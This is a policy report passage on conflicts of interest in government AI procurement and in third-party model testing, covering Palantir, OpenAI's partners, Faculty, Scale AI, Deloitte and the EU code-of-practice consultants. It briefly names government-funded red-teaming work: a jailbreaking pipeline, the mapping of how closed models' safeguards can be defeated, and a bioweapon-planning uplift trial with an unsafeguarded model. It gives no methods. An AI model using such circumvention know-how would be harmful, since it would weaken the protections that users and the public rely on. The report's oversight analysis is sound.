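A jury found that SAIC had broken its promises to the NRC to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest, and the appeals court upheld that verdict. Witnesses disagreed about whether SAIC's analysis had suffered, so only the nondisclosure was proven. McKinsey's FDA contracts are a similar case, but the evidence is less conclusive. Neither the FDA nor the committee found a record that McKinsey had disclosed its opioid clients, but no court has ruled on the question.

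In Future Combat Systems and Deepwater, the government already knew that the contractors had a stake in the outcome, so more disclosure would have helped little. The government lacked staff with the skill and authority to challenge the contractors. FedRAMP had capable reviewers for GCC High, and they challenged Microsoft, but by the time they reached a conclusion, the government no longer felt able to act on it.

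It is harder to prove that a conflict of interest changed a contractor's advice than that the contractor failed to disclose the conflict. Investigators could trace the edits in McKinsey's memo to the senior partner who advised Purdue because the partners had argued about them by email and a congressional committee had obtained the messages. If he had made his suggestions by phone before anyone wrote a draft, the memo might have looked much the same, and nobody outside the firm could have traced them to him.

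## What contract records show about AI intermediaries

Public databases list the contractor, the agency, the price and a short description for most unclassified US government contracts. Companies also announce their partnerships with AI developers, partly to attract customers. Outsiders can use these sources to work out how AI reaches agencies and which intermediaries have ties to developers, but not what the intermediaries told the government about the models. They also cannot read the internal emails of today's AI contractors, as the House committee read McKinsey's.

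### How much the government buys, and from whom

Gregory Dawson, James Denford and Kevin Desouza have tracked federal AI contracts since 2022. For Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, they searched a commercial database for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743, up from 961 in 2024 and 472 in 2022, according to their *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026).

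Agencies had obligated, or committed to pay, $7.2 billion on these contracts, up from $675 million in 2024. The potential value, the most that agencies could spend if they used every option, had risen from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. These totals come from *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a summary of the study by Dawson, Denford and Desouza. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value, and only 28 of 441 federal agencies had any AI contracts. Federal contracts of every kind were on course to pass $1 trillion in fiscal year 2026, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026), so AI is still a small part of what the government buys.

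Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. (This SAIC was spun off in 2013. Its former parent, now called Leidos, is the company that advised the nuclear regulator.) None of the five trains the leading general-purpose models. Most of the money therefore appears to go to firms that stand between the government and those models, although Palantir in particular also sells a lot of its own software.

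The growth figures depend heavily on what is counted. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reported $5.6 billion in obligations over three years, with growth of only 6%. An earlier Brookings study, which ended in 2024, found that obligations grew by more than 150%, to $675 million. A keyword search misses AI contracts whose descriptions do not mention AI. It also shows growth when officials start adding the term to descriptions of work they were already buying.

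Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, used procurement records and interviews to trace military spending by company and programme. They found that Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and that its defence revenue had typically grown by 54% a year since 2016. Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, earned $76 billion. Counting by company avoids the keyword problem, but it also includes military sales that don't involve AI.

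Toh and Ayoub also estimate that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Their examples include contract ceilings that the government may never reach. In 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but the Brennan Center's records show only $71 million obligated under it. An integrator's stake in a programme lies between the amount obligated and the ceiling, because it includes work the firm only hopes to get.

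### Which intermediaries have ties

Booz Allen, the auditor in the SWIFT case, announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2026. According to Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*, Booz Allen's engineers get technical help, specialized training, and more insight into OpenAI's plans for future products. In return, OpenAI hears from people who use its models in the field, which the companies describe as a feedback loop.

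Early knowledge of a developer's plans could be one of Tirole's non-cash favours, although the companies have announced this arrangement. This knowledge helps Booz Allen compete for government work, and OpenAI could share less with a partner that embarrassed it. But Booz Allen's feedback may also help OpenAI make its models safer. The risk for an agency is that Booz Allen reports a fault to OpenAI and not to the agency.

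OpenAI made similar agreements with Leidos in January and with Accenture Federal Services in May. Accenture, which has also bought the British AI firm Faculty, is to help agencies move from trying AI to using it routinely. Three large contractors have become OpenAI partners within six months, so an agency that wants a second opinion on an OpenAI model has fewer firms without ties to the company to ask.

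Smaller intermediaries also have ties to AI developers. Koppelman and Spendley report in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* that Ask Sage, a chatbot platform for government users, runs on models from several developers. The contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage in November 2025 for $250 million. Scale AI has a contract worth up to $50 million to test language models for the Defense Logistics Agency. Meta, which develops such models, now owns 49% of Scale AI.

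| Intermediary | Work for government | Tie to a developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Supplies data analysis and targeting software to the military | Anthropic provided Claude to the military through Palantir's systems as of March 2026 | Toh and Ayoub |
| Amazon | Hosts military data and software | Anthropic also provided Claude through Amazon's systems | Toh and Ayoub |
| Google | Hosts military data and software | Develops Gemini, which it also sells to the Pentagon | Toh and Ayoub |
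| Booz Allen Hamilton | Adapts and installs AI for defence and intelligence agencies | Gets training and product plans from OpenAI | Lyons-Burt |
| Accenture Federal Services | Helps agencies put AI into routine use | Partnership with OpenAI, including a lab for AI agents | Lyons-Burt |
| Leidos | Supplies technology services to defence and civilian agencies | Partnership with OpenAI | Lyons-Burt |
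| Ask Sage (BigBear.ai) | Runs a chatbot platform for the Army and other military users | Depends on models from Google and other developers | Koppelman and Spendley |
| Scale AI | Labels training data and tests language models | Meta owns 49% and hired its chief executive | Toh and Ayoub |

These ties probably differ considerably in strength. Ask Sage can offer its users another model if one developer becomes difficult, so no single developer has much power over it. It still benefits when agencies keep using chatbots, whoever makes them. Google has the most direct interest, because it would be judging its own product if the Pentagon asked it how well Gemini was working. Two of the Pentagon's cloud hosts are also major investors in AI developers, Amazon in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. These investments resemble the shared ownership that was associated with more favorable ratings at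 Moody's.

Scale AI's contract is the most relevant to safety assessments because it is for testing. Bias could show up as lenient results for Meta's models or harsh results for its competitors' models. The contract began in September 2024, before Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, so an agency that checked for conflicts only when it signed would have missed this one.

### No-bid purchases from Palantir

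Federal agencies normally have to let companies compete for a contract or explain in writing why they did not. Palantir has received some large orders without competition. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, lists a January 2026 order for Palantir licences worth up to $64.6 million and an Army order in March worth up to $38.7 million. In both cases the official reason was that only one company could supply the product.

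The two entries also show how awkward these databases are to use. Each labels its order both "sole source" and "full & open", the usual term for open competition. The January order is titled "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses", so a search for "AI" in titles would miss it.

In August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, told officials to buy much more from Palantir. His memo, with the subject line "Funding Palantir", directed them to spend up to $243.9 million on the company's services by March 31, 2027, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) reports that he also asked them to look for ways to spend more after that date. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) describes the memo as a draft.

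Feinberg praised the software for making the defence industry more efficient, for instance by flagging munitions delays, but he did not address the justification that the rules require for buying without competition. *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that his memo skips that process. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026), defence officials would not answer all of the press's questions about the memo, and the department has not disclosed which products it covers. Officials could still write a justification for each order, and Palantir may be the only company able to do some of this work.

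Competition matters for oversight as well as price. Rival bidders have a reason to point out a product's weaknesses, and officials who compare several products learn what a good one can do. If a contract is awarded without competition, a written justification at least gives auditors something to check. Without competition or a justification, the Pentagon depends more on Palantir for information about Palantir's software and any outside model that runs on it.

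The effect on Palantir's own incentives is less clear. A company with $244 million of promised work has more to lose if officials catch it hiding a fault, and it depends less on AI developers' goodwill. But officials who have told everyone to buy from Palantir may be slow to punish it.

Agencies do not always give Palantir what it wants. In May 2026 the company was fighting the Defense Intelligence Agency for the chance to bid on a new data analysis system. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it argued that the agency was breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. In August GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026) listed a protest by the company against the same agency as dismissed. GAO can dismiss a protest for procedural reasons or because the agency has agreed to reconsider, so the listing alone does not show that Palantir's argument was wrong.

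In Britain, buyers have to publish a little more about such decisions. The Ministry of Defence's notice for its own Palantir agreement has a heading for the reasons behind a direct award, the British term for a contract awarded without competition, and another for whether officials prepared or revised a conflicts of interest assessment. Readers can see whether officials considered conflicts, but not what they concluded.

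### Buying directly from developers

While expanding its business with Palantir, the Pentagon began buying AI directly from its developers. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On December 9 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told all staff to use it. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT. GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by then, and Nextgov reported almost 1.7 million in July 2026.

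The launch of GenAI.mil was bad news for Ask Sage, whose purchase BigBear had announced 29 days earlier. Ask Sage had more than 100,000 government users and two military contracts together worth $59 million, including a five-year agreement to run the Army's chatbot platform. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, called the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic". By February, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard platform, and the Navy had made it mandatory.

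Koppelman and Spendley, who report this, work for Hunterbrook Media. An affiliated investment fund had bet that BigBear's share price would fall, so Hunterbrook had a financial interest in making the company's prospects look poor. But the basic facts do not depend on Hunterbrook's judgement, because the user numbers and the branches' decisions come from DefenseScoop, and Toh and Ayoub also describe the launch with Gemini. The evidence that Ask Sage would lose money is weaker, because the Army kept its existing tools available and Ask Sage said it could handle secret and top secret data, which GenAI.mil could not do at first.

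Civilian agencies have also been changing how they buy. Under the OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices with software companies for the whole government. GSA estimates the savings at more than $1.6 billion and has agreed to extend some of the deals (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). In October 2026 it made its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland software firm (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

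Buying directly removes the bias of a reseller or platform company with its own stake in the sale. But the agency then hears about the model mainly from the developer, which has an even larger stake. The agency may also find it harder to compare models. Ask Sage advertised that it ran several models at once to check their answers against one another, and Chaillan complained that GenAI.mil's users had to start again whenever they switched models. He had a product to sell, but easier comparison would help an agency notice when one model is worse.

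GenAI.mil also replaced NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force had built itself, which had more than 700,000 users across the department. The Air Force shut it down at the end of 2025 and gave users three weeks to move. Running NIPRGPT presumably taught Air Force staff something about how such systems fail, and they will have fewer chances to learn this from a platform that depends on outside models.

The large integrators are still needed even when agencies buy AI models directly, because somebody has to connect a model to an agency's own data and procedures. OpenAI signed its agreements with Leidos, Accenture and Booz Allen after GenAI.mil launched.

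### What the records leave out

The public record of a contract names the prime contractor but often not the companies that supply it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires prime contractors to report their larger subcontracts, but it exempts general supply agreements that serve several contracts. A company-wide licence for an AI model could fall under that exemption. Toh and Ayoub note that Saildrone and Shield AI, which make drones for the military, rely on Palantir for key parts of their technology, so Palantir can gain from a contract awarded in either company's name.

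Resale margins are even harder to find. When a reseller such as Carahsoft sells an agency a developer's software, the award notice shows the price the agency paid but not the reseller's share. The agency may not know that share either. For large contracts without enough competition, a 1962 law requires companies to give the government certified cost figures, which might reveal what an integrator pays a developer. But Congress has exempted commercial products, and the Pentagon has used that exemption to buy licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System, its main targeting software. Even certified costs would not reveal what a developer pays an integrator for other work.

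The Pentagon also buys much of its newest technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules. Its spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were of this kind. Hegseth has told the department to buy software through these agreements or through "commercial solutions openings", another fast procedure. Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money spent through those openings in fiscal 2025, though this was only $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026).

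Classified spending is the largest gap in the contract records. Intelligence units within the Pentagon can keep all their AI spending secret, and the military does not publish its lists of AI projects. The intelligence agencies' main cloud contract is reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, which could be more than the total obligations in the Brookings count. Even some well-known projects are hard to trace. Toh and Ayoub could not find a public procurement record for Titan, a Palantir system that combines battlefield data for the Army.

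Agencies sometimes acquire AI without an AI contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that companies have introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. If a supplier adds a chatbot to software that an agency already uses, the agency may have a new AI system without a new award notice, and perhaps without anyone having tested it.

Even with better spending records, researchers could not tell whether a tie had changed a safety assessment. Baghai and Becker could study a similar question about credit ratings in India because they had data on payments, ratings and later defaults. To do the same for AI, researchers would need each integrator's income from developers, its acceptance reports and records of how the systems later performed. US agencies do not routinely publish any of these, although they could collect them all under their own contracts.

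## Firms paid by governments to test AI models

Some governments pay contractors to test AI models or to write the tests. Officials use the results to judge how dangerous the models are. Britain and the United States have both given this work to firms that also do business with AI developers.

### Faculty

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new British government team, wrote in its first progress report that a "neutral third party" needed to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. It warned that AI companies might otherwise be "marking their own homework". That same month its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave a £487,325 contract to Faculty, a London consultancy that was already a partner of OpenAI.

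Other firms could not bid for the contract because only Faculty could supply the work "owing to technical reasons", according to DSIT's award notice, *AI Safety Research Services*. The notice describes the work as a link to "a unique capability Faculty have" but does not explain that capability. The Taskforce soon had 11 partner organizations, several of which also tested AI models, according to OpenMined, one of the 11, though they may have had different skills. Time was also short. Contracts Finder (2023), a government website that lists contracts, dates the work from September 5 to November 3 and links it to the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at the start of November.

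The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In January 2024 Faculty won a second contract without competition, for £1,054,475, and the award notice repeats the "technical reasons" wording. The work included a "jailbreaking pipeline" (a system for finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and research on using AI for targeted scam emails. Under a third contract, which was for £298,630 and ran from November 2024 to March 2025, Faculty mapped how attackers might defeat the safeguards of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems", according to DSIT (2024). The three contracts totalled £1.84 million.

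Faculty's best-documented tie is to OpenAI. In March 2023, six months before the first award, Faculty (2023) announced that OpenAI had chosen it as its first technical integration partner, to "evaluate, optimise and integrate" OpenAI's products for customers. Jolly (2025) reported in the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that Faculty resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's. Faculty had also tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. On Faculty's web page *AI Safety & Governance*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorses this kind of work, saying that OpenAI asks teams it trusts to "help us assert that our models are going to meet the safety standards" it has set.

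Testing a developer's models creates a problem even for a firm that resells nothing. If o1 was among the systems in the third contract, Faculty was looking for weaknesses in a model it had recently tested, and finding a serious weakness might have shown that its earlier testing missed something. DSIT did not name the systems, and Faculty did not tell the Guardian whose models it had tested.

The government had defended the choice of Faculty by saying that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". That is true, and a developer testing its own model would have a much stronger interest in the result. But a reseller also loses sales if a model gets a reputation for being unsafe. When the Guardian asked about the work, DSIT declined to discuss individual contracts. Faculty replied that governments and developers trusted it because it had worked on AI safety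 for a decade. As with the grant reviewers Li studied, this experience may justify accepting some bias, but it does not show that Faculty is unbiased.

Faculty also had good reasons not to mislead the institute. According to Jolly, Faculty had won government contracts worth at least £26.6 million, a large sum for a company with sales of £32 million in its latest financial year. After a scandal at the institute, Faculty could have lost work with the National Health Service and several ministries. Its income from OpenAI is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the value of the government contracts.

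Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, said Faculty had "questions to answer" about how it avoided using what it learned at the institute to gain an advantage in its other business. A firm that helps design a government's tests could later advise developers on how to pass them. That advice might make the models safer, but it would raise their test scores more than their safety.

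Jolly's article was mostly about Faculty's defence work. Faculty was working with the British company Hadean on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring drone swarms. The Guardian understood that this did not include weapons targeting, but Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it worked on lethal drones elsewhere. Such confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to find out what other interests the firm has, though the defence work does not by itself link Faculty to an AI developer.

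DSIT published the order form for the third contract, the AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024). Its special terms section reads "None", so that section adds no rule about Faculty's work for developers. But the form incorporates the government's standard terms, which require suppliers to avoid and report conflicts of interest. It also leaves the details of the work to a separate specification, where the institute could have set further conditions.

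In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty for about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. Faculty was already checking models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture*. The sale closed on March 16, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026). Two months later Accenture's US government business signed its partnership with OpenAI. If the British institute hires Faculty again, its contractor will be part of a company that helps sell OpenAI's models to the US government.

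No public record shows that Faculty softened a finding for the institute, but the findings are not public. The institute was paying Faculty to break safeguards, so it may have received some very unflattering results.

### Scale AI

Scale AI grew by preparing training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. In February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office gave it a one-year contract to work out how the military should test language models. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024), the company planned to write sets of military questions with good answers and keep them out of the models' training data. Defence staff would help write the answers, and several layers of reviewers would check them. Scale would then test models on the questions and summarize where each model was likely to fail.

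Much of this work depends on judgement. Each answer from a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs is right or wrong, but two accurate summaries of the same battle report can leave a commander with different impressions. The theory predicts that bias will do the most damage where testers must use judgement like this. However, Scale was to share the judging with defence staff, which would have made it harder for the company to favour one developer unnoticed.

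A year later the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, chose Scale as the first outside company authorized to assess models on its behalf. The two would design the tests together and Scale would run them. Developers could volunteer their models and then decide whether to share the results with the government, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. They could therefore keep bad results private. Scale argued that the arrangement would make it easier for small developers to have their models tested and would save governments the cost of building their own laboratories.

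Meta bought its 49% stake in Scale in June 2025 for $14.3 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. The deal also expanded the two companies' business with each other, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. They had already created and sold Defense Llama, a language model for military use, together, according to Wikipedia's article on Scale.

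Other developers worried about sharing data with a company half owned by a competitor. OpenAI's finance chief said OpenAI would keep working with Scale (Fortune, 2025), but Data Phoenix soon relayed reports that OpenAI and Google were dropping Scale's services.

To reassure Scale's customers, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information. They said that Wang would have no part in daily operations and that directors would step aside from matters where they had a conflict of interest. Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta had no "preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting rights.

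These safeguards mainly protect secrets. For example, they should stop Meta from learning what OpenAI has asked Scale to do. They do less to stop Scale's testers from going easy on Meta's models, because the testers already know that Meta owns half the company. The Indian rating agencies that Baghai and Becker studied also had internal barriers, but still gave higher ratings to companies that bought their consulting services.

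The Pentagon's business with Scale grew after the deal. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the limit to $500 million. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) attributes the increase to demand from across the department. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), published on Scale's website, explains that any part of the department can order any Scale product under the agreement without a new competition. One product is a platform on which officials can adapt a language model, test it and use it on classified networks, so the Pentagon can buy a system from Scale and judge it with Scale's tools.

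It is harder to tell what became of Scale AI's work for the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) still cited the partnership as a model to follow. Scale is not the government's only source of information about new models, because CAISI also has agreements with developers that let the government test models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that month, according to NIST, its parent agency.

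Scale's article argues that the government relies too much on developers to disclose the risks of their own systems, and that outside evaluators should do more of the testing. It gives recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. It does not mention that Meta, which competes with both, holds a stake in Scale. The argument is good regardless of who makes it, but an official reading the article should know about the stake.

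No public evidence shows that Meta's stake has affected Scale's tests. Some of Scale's work would be easy to check. For example, other laboratories can run models on Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of academic questions that Scale helped create, and compare scores. Bias would be much harder to detect in military questions that only Scale and the Pentagon have seen.

### Deloitte and Gryphon Scientific

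In January 2024 the British institute hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, without competition. Gryphon employed some of the few people who know enough biology to judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a weapon. The award notice, DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), cites the same "technical reasons" as the notices for Faculty. The institute later extended the work from eight weeks to twelve, which raised the price from about £268,000 to £392,000 (DSIT, 2024).

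The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon's business later that year. In July 2024 the institute chose Deloitte's British firm from four bidders for a £400,000 contract to write automated tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Deloitte's national firms are legally separate, so Gryphon's former staff may not have done this work.

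Deloitte also assesses models for Anthropic. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The difference between the groups' scores measured "uplift", or how much the model helped. *Human uplift trials* draws on Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests.

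A grader who wanted to please Anthropic could have made the model look safer by giving lower marks to the plans written with Claude's help. The outcome gives no sign of this, since Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models had needed (*System Card*, 2025). This is only weak evidence of Deloitte's impartiality, because Anthropic also considered many other tests. Hiding from graders which plans came from which group would be a better protection, since they could not then favour the model.

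Deloitte is also a customer of Anthropic. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that Deloitte would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A large customer has some reason to want an honest test, because it will suffer if the product is unsafe. But Deloitte also advises clients, including government agencies, on using AI, and a bad result for Claude would be awkward for a firm that had just given it to its entire staff. Like Meta's stake in Scale, this tie came after the government contract. Anthropic announced it more than a year after Deloitte won the British work.

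Governments may be getting less independent advice than they think, even without bias. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Deloitte helped develop tests of whether AI could carry out long virology tasks, working with the biosecurity groups SecureBio and Signature Science, according to *SecureBio*, a short summary of their role. If the same specialists write tests for a developer and a government, both sets may miss the same danger. The British institute might then treat its own result as confirmation of Anthropic's, even though the same team decided what both sets of tests should look for.

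### How the British institute's contracts changed

The institute has held more competitions since its first year. In July 2025 it chose Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research group, to help test models' hacking skills and their ability to act on their own. The contract is worth up to £5 million and drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organizations. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Two years earlier, DSIT had said publicly that only Faculty could do the work it needed. The 18 bids suggest the market had grown, though they do not show that every bidder could do the work.

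| Contractor | Date | Value | Work | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | September 2023 | £487,325 | Safety research before the summit | 1 |
| Gryphon Scientific | January 2024 | £392,487 | Research for the safety programmes | 1 |
| Faculty | January 2024 | £1,054,475 | Jailbreaking, scam emails and other research | 1 |
| Deloitte | July 2024 | £400,000 | Chemistry and biology tests | 4 |
| Smarter Society | October 2024 | £2.3 million | Running a fund for outside evaluations | Not stated |
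| Faculty | November 2024 | £298,630 | Mapping models' safeguards | Not stated |
| Rethink Priorities | July 2025 | Up to £5 million | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | 18 |
| Prolific | August 2025 | £5 million | Recruiting people for studies | 2 |
| SaferAI | October 2025 | £63,543 | Reviewing the institute's methods | 1 |

A non-profit can have ties to a developer even though it has no shareholders. It may depend on a foundation whose founder owns shares in an AI company, or take grants directly from a developer. Its researchers may hope to work for a developer. Donors can have strong opinions about AI risk, which could make a group they fund too harsh as easily as too lenient. The notice for the Rethink Priorities contract gives the scoring in detail but does not cover bidders' funding.

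Some contracts leave little room for bias because the contractor does not judge anything. The survey company Prolific recruits people for about 20 of the institute's uplift studies, with around 200 participants in each, according to the award notice. Prolific could recruit badly, but it would struggle to make one developer's model look safer than another's. The studies are also far larger than the trial Deloitte graded for Anthropic, so chance should affect the results less.

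SaferAI, a French non-profit, reviewed the institute's own methods for assessing risks under another contract awarded without competition. The only explanation in the notice is "absence of competition for technical reason".

In 2025 the European Union's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on AI safety, divided into six lots. Most of the lots covered a single type of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons. Dividing the work this way limits how much of it one firm's ties can affect. It does not help if every qualified bidder for a lot has worked for the same developers, which could happen in a field as small as biosecurity testing.

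### What outsiders can learn from the results

No public record shows that vendor ties changed the result of a government AI test by any contractor, including Faculty, Scale, Deloitte and the institute's other contractors. But outsiders would probably not know if this had happened, because the published material leaves out almost everything they would need to detect it.

Award notices typically identify the contractor but not the models it tested. Some are also hard to find. DSIT titled the second Faculty notice "1054475", which is the price in pounds, and the Prolific notice "5000000". It published the notice for the Smarter Society contract in October 2025, six months after the work was due to end. That contract paid for running a fund that bought tests from other groups, which the notice does not name.

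The British institute's published results do not show which firm tested which system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines findings from more than 30 advanced systems to show how quickly AI is improving. A report like this can be accurate about the overall trend even if one contractor was too lenient with one model, and readers would have no way to find the error.

British officials know which systems Faculty examined in late 2024 and what it reported about each. They could therefore check whether Faculty found fewer weaknesses in OpenAI's models than the British institute's own staff did, and whether the same was true for developers that were not Faculty's clients. Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published such a comparison.

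Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 names Deloitte as the grader of the weapons trial, along with the two companies that supplied the participants. Readers can look up what else those firms do for Anthropic and decide how far to trust the result. The British government also publishes its contractors' names, but separately from the results, so a reader who knows that Faculty worked for both OpenAI and the institute still cannot tell which findings to doubt.

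## The consultants who supported the EU's AI code of practice

Governments also hire outside firms when they write rules for AI developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, hired three organizations to help with a code of practice under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. All three had ties to companies that the code would cover.

The code is for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled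 in extremis by European Commission* reports that developers who do not sign must prove they are meeting their obligations. Developers therefore have a good reason to want a lenient code, which would make it easier to comply with a law they cannot opt out of.

The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the process, chose the experts partly for their independence. According to the AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this included having no financial interests. The office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, for support. It used a 2022 framework contract, a standing agreement that lets the Commission order individual jobs later.

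### The consultants' ties

Two campaign groups that oppose corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting of the code and published their findings in April 2025. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, they interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones from Microsoft and Google. Much of the evidence about the consultants came from the firms' public statements about themselves, so it is easier to check than the insiders' accounts and depends less on the groups' views.

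In 2023 Wavestone announced that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Wavestone received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. It had also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.

Earlier reports said that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. That may have been accurate, because if the French companies paid for the Copilot work, Microsoft was Wavestone's partner and not its client. A conflict check that covered only clients would then have missed the tie.

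It is also uncertain whether a lenient or a strict code would have been better for Wavestone's business. Microsoft, whose goodwill was valuable to Wavestone, wanted a lenient code, but stricter rules might have brought in more clients who needed compliance advice.

Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, also has partnerships with AI developers. By early 2025 it was describing itself as "a key partner" to technology companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. These ties are Accenture's, and the investigation did not establish whether Intellera's staff on the contract had any dealings with those companies.

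CEPS took money directly from developers. Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership cost €15,000 to €30,000 a year before tax, so the five together would have paid €75,000 to €150,000 a year. The benefits included "input on CEPS research priorities".

### What the consultants did

Insiders told the campaign groups that the consultants managed relations with stakeholders, handled external communications and collected questions and comments before meetings. The consultants also reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafting. In the published accounts, no insider describes the consultants as writing the code.

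The 13 experts had more than 1,400 consultation submissions and feedback forms to consider, and presumably relied on summaries for many of them. The figures come from the correspondence of Mateus Carvalho, a researcher who asked the Commission for documents about the process in December 2025 through AsktheEU, a website for such requests. He lists roughly 427 submissions to the first consultation, followed by 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 379 on the second and 265 on the third.

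A summary can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose, to invent an example, that 60 respondents asked for mandatory testing by outsiders in their forms on the first draft. One summary might give that number and name the universities among the 60. Another might include only the line "some respondents favoured more testing". Both would be accurate, but an expert who read only the second would have little reason to change the draft.

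Developers could make up for a poor summary more easily than other participants. They attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, where they could explain their position in person. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops, and in the larger meetings they could not speak or type comments. They submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Because these organizations relied more on their written comments, careless or biased summaries would have hurt them most.

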